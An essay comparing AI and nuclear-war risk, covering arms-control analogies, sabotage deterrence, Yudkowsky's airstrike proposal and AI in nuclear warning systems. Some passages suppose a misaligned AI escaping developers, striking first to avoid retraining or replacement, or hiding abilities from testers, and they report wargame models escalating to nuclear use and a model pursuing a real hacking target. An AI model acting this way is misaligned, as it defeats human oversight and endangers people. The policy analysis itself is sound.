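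The war could therefore discourage America's enemies from building nuclear weapons and tempt its friends to build them. The number of nuclear-armed states has not changed since North Korea's first test in 2006, and building a bomb is still slow, expensive and dangerous. But the old bargain offered countries some security in return for not having one, and that offer is harder to make to a country whose inspected nuclear sites have just been bombed.

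In a July 2024 lecture, before most of this happened, Toby Ord judged that nuclear risk had increased since his book because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and a possible new arms race (*The Precipice revisited*, Ord 2024). But the risk would have to increase enormously to change his ranking. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at about one in ten. If that is right, making the catastrophe certain would multiply the risk by ten, raising Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war to 1%, still a tenth of his figure for AI. To close the rest of the gap, nuclear wars would also have to become much deadlier, which is one reason the end of limits on arsenals matters.

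## Could the methods that restrained nuclear weapons restrain AI?

Even in its present state, the system for restraining nuclear weapons goes far beyond anything that exists for AI, and governments could try to copy it. Most people who rank AI above nuclear weapons as a threat doubt that a copy would work, because they think nuclear restraint depends a lot on the nature of the weapons.

| | Nuclear weapons | AI |
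| --- | --- | --- |
| Scarce ingredient | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, though anyone can copy a finished model |
| What inspectors can count | Missiles, bombers and warheads | Chips and data centers, but not a model's abilities |
| Commercial value | None | Very large |
| Who builds it | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| When the harm could come | When somebody uses the weapon | Possibly during development |

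Scholars know these differences well. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) of Uppsala University searched academic databases and the web and found 43 works on AI risk or governance that draw explicit lessons from nuclear history. Scholars who draw these lessons usually justify the comparison by pointing out that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, affect the balance of power and could do harm on a global scale. They also raise most of the differences in the table, along with the speed of AI progress, and note that nothing has yet produced the kind of agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima produced about the bomb.

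### Where the differences bite

The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Moscow the design of the Nagasaki bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union still needed four years to test a copy, largely because it had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium. Someone who stole a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) adds that models spread cheaply once their makers release them, and suspects that treaties may be too slow to keep up.

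AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors enforcing the 1987 missile treaty told the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads. Nobody can yet prove to a suspicious rival that an AI model lacks a dangerous ability. A test can show that a model has the ability, but a model may fail the test because the testers asked in the wrong way or because it was hiding what it can do.

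Profit makes AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons. South Africa lost no export industry when it dismantled its bombs, but a country that gave up advanced AI would lose medicines, software and economic growth. AI's civilian uses are also harder to separate from its dangerous ones. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could offer its members nuclear power without giving them bombs, but the same AI model might design both a vaccine and a pathogen.

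The role of private companies may be less of an obstacle to restraint than it seems. A government can order a company to stop, and can fine it or jail its managers if it refuses. Nobody could do that to Washington or Moscow during the Cold War. But a government may not want to use this power if it sees its companies as competing with a rival's.

The biggest obstacle to copying nuclear arms control is that AI could do harm before it is deployed. Warheads kill nobody while they stay in storage, so treaties have allowed states to keep thousands of them. If a misaligned superintelligence could escape its developers during testing, no number would be safe to own. A treaty would have to stop people from building one, even though nobody could yet be sure that it was dangerous.

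### Can anyone deter an AI?

Deterrence works on leaders who want to survive and have a country to lose. A misaligned AI might care about its own survival only as a means to some other end, and it might accept the destruction of most of its copies if the rest could still pursue that end. Retaliation also needs a target, and if the copies were running in commercial data centers around the world, people would have to bomb their own cities to hit them.

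The logic of a first strike makes this worse, since anyone who expects an attack and has little to fear from retaliation is tempted to strike first. AI companies routinely retrain and replace their models. A system with lasting aims of its own would know this and expect people to do the same to it, so only the threat of retaliation would deter it from striking first. Retaliation would do severe damage today because AI depends on people to run power stations and repair computers, but the threat would weaken as machines took over that work.

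An AI with aims would at least have something to lose, so people might be able to bargain with it for a while. Deterrence between the superpowers lasted because neither found a way to escape the other's missiles. An AI that was quickly becoming more capable would have less reason to expect its weakness to last, and might wait until it was no longer weak.

The people who build AI could still be deterred, because they fear retaliation and need things that others can see and count.

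### Chips in place of uranium

The most capable AI models need thousands of specialized chips. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, which makes them hard to hide. In a 2023 study included in Hatz's review, Baker argues that checking an AI treaty could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrated on hardware. Sastry and colleagues, whose work is also in the review, warn that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive.

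Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a treaty along these lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor training runs above 10²². The ban is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as it would allow. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored building.

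If each H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a secret group with 16 of them would reach the limit in:

10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

That is slow enough to be reassuring, but only while training methods stay the same. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and physics keeps that amount from changing much. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI ability has been falling by a factor of about three a year, according to an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes 16,000 chips to train today would take 16 in a little over six years.

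Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban research into better training methods too. They say banning research is normally a bad idea, but think this ban is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the work. Inspectors would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. States have some experience with restricting research. The United States, for example, has limited the publication of nuclear research since the 1940s. But AI methods are already in textbooks and known to people in dozens of countries.

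The draft treaty would also let existing chips stay in use. A government could openly break the agreement and start a large training run before anyone stopped it, much as Iran's stock of enriched uranium puts it close to being able to build a bomb. Scher and colleagues accept this risk in order to keep the benefits of current AI. In November 2025, they thought the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, and that delay would weaken it. They also admitted there was no political will to adopt it.

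### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, controlling nuclear weapons looked at least as hopeless as controlling AI does now. That March, a group of American officials and scientists under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. The authority would spread its plants across several countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know at once, and the other countries could fall back on the plants on theirs.

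Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his representative, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June. He added that violators should face swift punishment and that no state should be able to veto it. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning the bomb and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. On 1 July, while the talks continued, the United States exploded an atomic bomb at Bikini Atoll. A UN commission endorsed the American plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation.

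According to Hatz, the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe see these years as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed giving up a decisive weapon. They attribute the plan's failure to growing hostility between the superpowers, fears about sovereignty, too much secrecy and American domestic politics. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who put more weight on the Soviet belief that the United States wanted to lock in its advantage. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb*, doubted that a different American policy would have kept Stalin from building his own bomb.

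If Boudreaux and colleagues are right, a better offer might have helped, and whoever designs an AI treaty should avoid favoring the leading country. That is hard because a freeze would leave American companies using some of the best models in the world. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead among the drawbacks of their plan, but Beijing might reasonably see a freeze as preserving that lead. If Holloway is right, no treaty would be good enough for a government determined to have the technology.

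The Baruch Plan's failure did not prevent later agreements. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible once both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The treaty opened for signature in 1968, 22 years after Baruch's speech. People who rank AI first doubt that there would be 22 years to recover from a failed AI treaty. Yudkowsky nevertheless finds some hope in the nuclear record. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he recalls that keeping the bomb from spreading to every country did not require a world dictatorship, as some people in the 1940s and 1950s thought it would, and that most people have never had to obey an IAEA inspector.

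### Learning from a poor match

Hatz's main finding is that many of the 43 works make arguments that don't depend on AI and nuclear weapons being very similar. Some use concepts such as deterrence to describe a rivalry more precisely, including how it differs from the nuclear one. Some look for mistakes to avoid. Others use the Baruch Plan to show that serious governments have considered very ambitious ideas before. Critics of an "IAEA for AI" point out that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and Hatz counts that as a useful lesson from the comparison too.

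This is a fair defense of the analogy, though her method favors it somewhat because she included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history. The defense also sets a low standard, since a comparison can help researchers think without giving any assurance that a treaty would work.

Some nuclear precedents require much less of governments. During the cold war, the superpowers used *confidence-building measures*, such as exchanging information, to lower the risk of war without limiting weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think it may be too early for AI arms control, and suggest such measures for military AI in the meantime. The Manchester Compact that Britain plans to seek as president of the G20 in 2027 would be broadly similar. The UK Prime Minister's Office said in November 2026 that it would cover human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents.

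Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed laws that would let a government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike most nuclear treaties, these laws would apply during development, when people who fear a takeover think the danger begins. But Amodei opposes a general pause, and his proposed wait is far shorter than the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

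### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way to restrain AI without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their proposal *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with spying and cyberattacks and bombing data centers only as a last resort. The threat of sabotage is meant to deter every state from trying.

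One advantage of the argument is that it doesn't require governments to agree about misaligned AI. AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* explains that a state's rivals have a reason to stop it from building a superintelligence whether or not it keeps control of the system. A state that keeps control can threaten its rivals, and losing control would put everyone in danger. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer critics by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while another turned a lead in AI into lasting dominance.

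That may well be true, but it doesn't make the arrangement stable. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can wait to see whether one comes. Under MAIM, it has to act before the harm occurs, based on a guess about how close a rival is to superintelligence. This puts governments under the same pressure to act early that makes nuclear crises dangerous when weapons are vulnerable to attack. It also gives them a reason to put data centers underground.

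Nobody knows how much sabotaging AI development would achieve. Around 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on to install thousands more. An AI company could also recover by keeping copies of its models elsewhere and resuming training on other chips. Sabotage would probably delay AI development, which helps only if somebody uses the time to make AI safer or to reach an agreement.

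### Yudkowsky on risking nuclear war

In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little. In an article for TIME he called instead for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

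He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI took priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange. He said nuclear-armed members of the alliance should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

The article caused an uproar. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that if China or the United States bombed a data center in the other country, the attack would start a war, "full stop". Two days after publication, Yudkowsky explained that he had proposed a conventional strike, not a nuclear one, and that the nuclear risk would come from the target's retaliation. He supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He compared the idea to Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He also argued that allies must state their intentions in advance, because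 countries have gone to war by accident after misreading one another.

His clarification answers the charge that he wanted to launch nuclear weapons, but his article still ranks avoiding extinction by AI above avoiding nuclear war. Vice's headline is crude, but it would describe his view correctly if nuclear war and extinction by AI were the only two choices.

Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that threatening countries that haven't signed would be extraordinary. A reader of a later copy of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* replied that Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor was no precedent, because it was unlawful and no treaty had authorized it. Yudkowsky thinks Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990 if the reactor had not been attacked, but the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded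 in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a secret weapons program. After the recent strikes on Iran, inspectors lost track of the country's most highly enriched uranium.

Neither Iraq nor Iran could retaliate with nuclear weapons. India's attack on Pakistani bases in May 2025 is a closer precedent because Pakistan has nuclear weapons, and the attack did not lead to their use. But Pakistan did not have to give up a technology that it thought might decide its future.

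Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, kept the main elements of the plan in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want international monitoring of anyone with more than eight of the best chips of 2024. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* quotes them as favoring "cyberattacks or sabotage or conventional airstrikes" against rogue data centers, even at the risk of nuclear war, because "data centers can kill more people than nuclear weapons". Transformer's *Book Review* calls their remedies draconian but understandable, given what they believe. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, more mainstream AI safety groups think the policies are unworkable and would wreck the world economy. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* argues that enforcement would very likely start a nuclear war and so cause the destruction it was meant to prevent.

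In April 2026 Yudkowsky applied the idea to North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear bombs. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that if North Korea stole chips and built an unmonitored data center, the other powers should threaten to destroy the center with conventional weapons unless it was shut down. He doubts that North Korea would respond to a strike with nuclear weapons, because that would end its government, but he thinks the strike should go ahead despite that possibility.

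### How sure would you have to be?

Some readers who discussed *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* thought Yudkowsky was only describing what it means to treat AI like nuclear proliferation. One critic replied that the plan made sense for somebody who was more than 99% sure of doom, and was "absolutely insane" for somebody who put the risk below 20%. A rough calculation helps to test this. Suppose that:

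- *p* is the chance that the data center, left alone, leads to human extinction
- *r* is the share of that danger that a strike would remove
- *q* is the chance that the strike starts an all-out nuclear war
- *L* is the expected loss from that war, as a fraction of the loss from extinction

The strike does more good than harm if:

*p* × *r* > *q* × *L*

Let *q* be 10%. In the largest war that Lili Xia's group modelled, about 85% of people die, so *L* is 0.85 for someone who counts only people alive today. For someone who counts only extinction, *L* is the chance that the war kills everyone, which the climate modeler Luke Oman put at no more than 1 in 10,000.

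| | Strike removes all the danger | Strike removes a tenth of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counting only people alive today | *p* must exceed 8.5% | *p* must exceed 85% |
| Counting only extinction | *p* must exceed 1 in 100,000 | *p* must exceed 1 in 10,000 |

The bottom row shows what the ranking implies if taken literally. Someone who cared only about extinction would risk billions of lives over an almost certainly harmless data center. A nuclear war could also do permanent damage without killing everyone. If one such war in a hundred led to an unshakable dictatorship or some other existential catastrophe, *p* would have to exceed 0.1% even for a perfectly effective strike, which is still a very low threshold.

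The top row shows that the critic's objection depends on how well strikes work. If bombing one building ended the danger, even a 20% chance of extinction would more than justify the strike. But the country might rebuild in secret, and *p* is the risk from a single data center, which must be lower than the risk from AI as a whole. Against China or Russia, *q* could also be far above 10%. Intelligence agencies would also have to estimate *p*, and they could be wrong, as they were about Iraq's weapons before the United States invaded in 2003.

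Yudkowsky would answer that the threat is meant to make the strike unnecessary. Bertrand Russell made a similar argument after Hiroshima, when only the United States had the bomb. He thought the West should press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic energy, even at the risk of war, and he expected Moscow to give in. Western governments did not take his advice, and by the time of his 1955 manifesto with Einstein, the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

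## Does AI raise the risk of nuclear war, and whose risk is that?

Suppose that in 2035 an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, an officer believes it, and a president orders a retaliatory strike that kills a billion people. Nuclear weapons would have killed them, but the war would not have happened without the AI. Anyone who estimates the risks from AI and nuclear weapons separately has to decide where to count those deaths, and the choice could change which risk ranks higher. How much the choice matters depends on how likely AI is to help start a nuclear war.

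### Finding hidden missiles

Second-strike capability depends on hiding submarines and truck-mounted missiles. They are hard to find partly because satellites, radars and underwater microphones collect far more data than people can examine. AI could go through all of it and combine traces too faint for an analyst to notice.

During the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) that better sensors, faster data processing and more accurate missiles were making mobile launchers much easier to find and destroy.

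An attacker would have to find nearly all of them, however. Suppose a country has five missile submarines at sea and its enemy has the same independent chance of locating each one. The chance of locating all five is:

- 0.5⁵ ≈ 3%, if the chance for each is 50%
- 0.9⁵ ≈ 59%, if the chance for each is 90%

Even in the second case, there is a 41% chance that at least one submarine survives, with enough warheads to destroy dozens of cities. The submarines' chances of survival may not be independent, since a breakthrough in detection could expose them all at once. But the defender can also use AI, for example to plan quieter routes or design better decoys. A leader would need extraordinary confidence in the technology to rely on it for an attack.

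Fear of such an attack could do harm by itself. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that an adversary's beliefs about AI matter as much as what AI can do. A government that suspects the enemy can find its submarines might build more warheads, keep them on higher alert or plan to launch at the first warning. Those steps would make an accidental war more likely even if the enemy couldn't find any submarines.

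### False alarms that people believe

Leaders have only minutes to respond to a warning of a nuclear attack. AI could give them more time to think by analyzing the sensor data faster, but a military could instead use the extra speed to plan for quicker launches, which would pressure its rivals to do the same.

Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 partly because the system was new. An officer might find it harder to doubt a system that had been right for years. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The Patriot was largely automated, and a Pentagon review found that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

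A crew's trust in a new warning system can cancel out a technical improvement. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an old system gives a false alarm once every ten years, and its crew recognizes 99% of these alarms as false. On average, the crew believes one false alarm every 1,000 years. A new AI system gives a false alarm only once every 1,000 years, but the crew believes it every time. The crew then believes false alarms just as often as before, even though the new system gives a hundredth as many.

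Developers have to train AI warning systems on simulated nuclear attacks because nobody has ever recorded a large real one. They therefore can't be sure that a system would recognize a real attack, or that it wouldn't mistake something else for one. An enemy or a terrorist group might also learn how to feed it false data.

### Attacking before a rival wins

AI could cause a nuclear war without playing any part in weapons or warning systems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) suggest that a country falling behind in AGI development would have a reason to go to war before its rival finishes if it believed AGI would give the rival a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world. They think this is especially plausible if the leading country can't credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate the others.

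Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves question whether AGI would give anyone that much power, but even a mistaken belief that it would is enough to start a war. A nuclear-armed state could bomb its rival's data centers to prevent a supremacy that the rival would never have achieved. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed a strategy of mutual sabotage that relies on the same incentive to stop a rival, and they hope to keep the violence well below the nuclear level.

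One list of catastrophic risks from AI includes preventive war as well as takeover by misaligned AGI, though many people would call such a war a nuclear war.

### Language models as wartime leaders

Militaries already use AI to support decisions, so it would be useful to know whether an AI adviser would be more cautious than a person in a nuclear crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

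The two countries were fictional but loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, each model announced what it intended to do and then secretly chose what it would actually do. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Nuclear moves carried a 5–15% chance of an accident, in which the program replaced the model's choice with a more extreme one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

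At least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the 21 games. In 76%, a model at least threatened a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two happened when the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's moves. The other side backed down after only 25% of nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession or surrendering.

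GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signaling. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained in one test may be dangerous in another. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the difference.

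These results are weak evidence about what AI would do in a real crisis. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and enough territory won the game. Using nuclear weapons could therefore help a model win. The instructions also encouraged escalation, since a leader in one scenario was told that the opportunity might not come again. No people played under the same rules, so we can't tell whether they would have used nuclear weapons less often. Payne also says that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that nobody is proposing to let language models make nuclear decisions.

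An earlier experiment that Payne cites, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, did include people. In a simulated crisis between the United States and China, the models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts, and the scenario's wording strongly affected their behavior. This is better evidence that AI advice could push a leader toward escalation, though the models were even older. Models also might not behave better if they knew the danger was real. In the UK AI Security Institute's hacking incident, Mythos 5 continued despite plentiful evidence that its target was a real person.

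### Could AI make nuclear war less likely?

AI could make false alarms much less dangerous if people kept checking them. In the invented example above, if the crew of the new system still recognized 99% of its false alarms, one would get through every 100,000 years instead of every 1,000. Most of the benefit therefore depends on how a military trains its officers and whether it gives them enough time to be skeptical.

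AI could also help countries check one another's arsenals. In 2021 American researchers found two of China's new missile-silo fields by looking through commercial satellite images. Software could search every new image of a country in the same way. The same software could also help somebody planning an attack find missiles. But counting silos is fairly safe, because they don't move and rivals usually know where they are. Second-strike capability is in danger only if an enemy can follow mobile launchers from minute to minute, so a treaty could let inspectors use images several weeks old.

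Better communication would help with accidents. Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) includes a proposal for an AI hotline between the United States and China, which a government could use to explain that a malfunctioning system, not an order, had caused an incident. A hotline could have helped the leaders in Payne's simulation, where accidents happened in 86% of the games and the other side had no reliable way to recognize them.

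Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that AI could revive nuclear diplomacy. Talks on nuclear weapons have stalled, but governments are worried enough about AI to discuss it, and they might agree on issues that involve both. Militaries take years to adopt new technology, so an agreement reached now could still shape what they deploy. AI companies' testing standards are partly public, so negotiators could refer to them without revealing military secrets.

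Nobody has measured whether AI raises or lowers nuclear risk overall. The harmful effects look easier to bring about than the helpful ones, because suspicion alone can lead a government to put its missiles on higher alert, while inspections and hotlines require rivals to cooperate. AI probably raises the risk at present, because relations between the nuclear powers are poor.

### What governments have promised

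The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, 60 of the 100 or so countries at a September 2024 summit in Seoul on military AI adopted a similar declaration, promising human control over "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. The declaration was not binding, and China did not sign it.

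China changed its position two months later. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's words, quoted in Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). This was the two countries' first agreement on the issue, and it followed months of Chinese resistance, described in GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing has since called the understanding a clear red line.

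The two governments have continued to talk under Donald Trump. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November. After Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). A nuclear launch would presumably count as a major military action, though he did not mention nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

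Perry World House points out that governments find it easy to disavow an AI that launches missiles by itself, but have made no formal commitment to renounce one. Such a commitment would also be hard to verify. In *Forecasting the AI and Nuclear Landscape* (Wehsener, Walker and colleagues, 2022), expert forecasters gave a 20% chance that the United States would make neural networks an essential part of its nuclear command systems by 2028 and that the public would know of it by 2038. They gave a 15% chance of the same happening in China. One forecaster thought China was more likely than the United States to do it (70% against 60%), but that China's use was less likely to become public (15% against 35%).

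Most of the danger would remain even if countries fully kept their promises. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a president who personally orders a launch because of an AI system's false alarm has not violated it. The Seoul declaration is broader, but neither prevents a country from using AI to track submarines or from attacking a rival that is close to building AGI.

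### Which column?

We can use invented numbers again to see what happens to the ranking. Suppose that the chances of a global catastrophe this century are:

- 4% from AI without a nuclear war
- 5% from a nuclear war in which AI plays no part
- 3% from a nuclear war that AI triggers

For simplicity, suppose also that at most one of these happens, so the total is 12%. Assume that 20% of the AI catastrophes and 2% of the nuclear wars kill everyone, which is close to what the superforecasters' medians implied in 2022.

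| How we count wars that AI triggers | AI catastrophe | Nuclear catastrophe | AI extinction | Nuclear extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As AI risk | 7% | 5% | 0.86% | 0.10% |
| As nuclear risk | 4% | 8% | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| As both | 7% | 8% | 0.86% | 0.16% |

Counting the 3% under one threat instead of the other reverses the ranking for catastrophe, but not for extinction. AI remains at least five times as dangerous there, because few of the nuclear wars it triggers would kill everyone. How the 3% is counted is therefore a serious problem for someone who ranks the two threats by deaths, but much less so for someone who ranks them by extinction.

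The last row shows how much catastrophe risk would disappear without each technology, which is how Toby Ord measures risk factors. Removing AI would eliminate 7 percentage points of risk, and removing nuclear weapons would eliminate 8. These add up to 15, more than the total of 12, because removing either technology would eliminate the same 3 points of war risk. Counting those points twice is correct when deciding what to work on, but it is a mistake to add the columns together or treat them as shares of a whole.

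Real cases would be harder to sort than these. If AI shortened every leader's decision time and raised the risk of nuclear war from 5% to 8%, nobody could say after a war whether it would have happened without AI. Doctors have the same difficulty with a smoker who gets lung cancer, even though they know smoking causes most cases of the disease.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey similarly disagreed about whether a catastrophe without AI is still imaginable. Part of the disagreement is about how far AI will spread into weapons, laboratories and government, but part may be about what counts as an AI disaster. If any involvement of AI is enough, AI's share of disasters will approach 100% as the technology spreads, even if it makes no disaster more likely. By that standard, almost every catastrophe would already count as an electricity disaster, though nobody ranks electricity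 as a threat to human survival.

The survey covered catastrophes "directly caused by AI", and forecasters could reasonably disagree about whether these include a war that people fought after an AI system made a mistake. They do seem to count some military accidents. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about smaller disasters, in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. Asking separately about nuclear wars that would not have happened without AI would show how much of the disagreement is about definitions.

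Carl Shulman points out that an all-out war could combine nuclear, biological and AI weapons, which is a harder problem for any ranking. Estimates of the risk from one kind of weapon usually assume that the rest of the world is working normally, or at least that nobody is using the other kinds. In the worst famine that Lili Xia's group modelled, about a billion people survive. The war would already have destroyed most of the laboratories that might have made a vaccine, and if an engineered disease then killed 99% of the survivors, about 10 million people would be left. That is still well above the 80,000 or fewer at which Luisa Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival. But autonomous weapons might go on attacking those people, and RAND's finding that some people would survive an AI-directed nuclear attack does not cover a war fought with all three kinds of weapon.

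## Is the ranking inconsistent?

Critics of the ranking often have no estimates of their own. They object that people who rank AI first demand proof that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but accept a plausible argument that AI would. If they are right, this double standard might put AI first even if nuclear weapons were the greater threat.

### Models for one threat, arguments for the other

Vasco Grilo could simulate nuclear wars and the soot they would produce, but nobody can simulate an AI takeover in the same way. Researchers can check each step from burning cities to famine, and lower their estimate of the risk if a step is weak. The case for extinction by AI consists mostly of reasoning about how a superintelligence would behave, which is much harder to check.

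Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, think this makes the AI numbers useless to governments. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they write that forecasters can justify a probability by counting similar cases, as car insurers do, or by calculating it from a theory. Without either, forecasters can only offer their own judgment and point to a good forecasting record. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from AI by counting extinct animals, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents, but none of these counts shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. There is also no theory to calculate from, so Narayanan and Kapoor call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

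They make an exception for asteroids. Thousands of small impacts show how frequency falls with size, and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.

The risk of extinction from nuclear war is harder to estimate than the risk from asteroids but easier than the risk from AI. Physics can be used to model how soot would affect the climate, though scientists disagree about the fires that would produce it. No theory predicts when leaders will go to war or what will happen to the last survivors. Grilo based his estimate of the chance of extinction after a famine on how long mammal species last, which is one of the kinds of evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor reject for AI. Anyone who applied their standard to both threats would also reject most estimates of extinction risk from nuclear war, including the low ones.

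They argue that a forecaster's record doesn't help much, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, but one never gives an answer below 1%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

Those figures assume that the two forecast different events, most of them not rare. A list of unlikely events would be a much better test. If somebody gave a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to think the estimates were too high:

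0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The test would still have to use other subjects, since nobody can observe 300 chances of extinction by AI.

This kind of exaggeration also can't explain why AI comes first. Suppose the true risks are 0.4% for AI and 0.001% for nuclear war. A forecaster who never goes below 0.1% will make AI look four times as dangerous as nuclear war instead of 400 times. Forecasters would put AI first by mistake only if a bias affected their estimates for AI more than their estimates for nuclear war. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest some possible sources of such a bias. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and among people who work on AI safety, a high estimate can be a way to show commitment.

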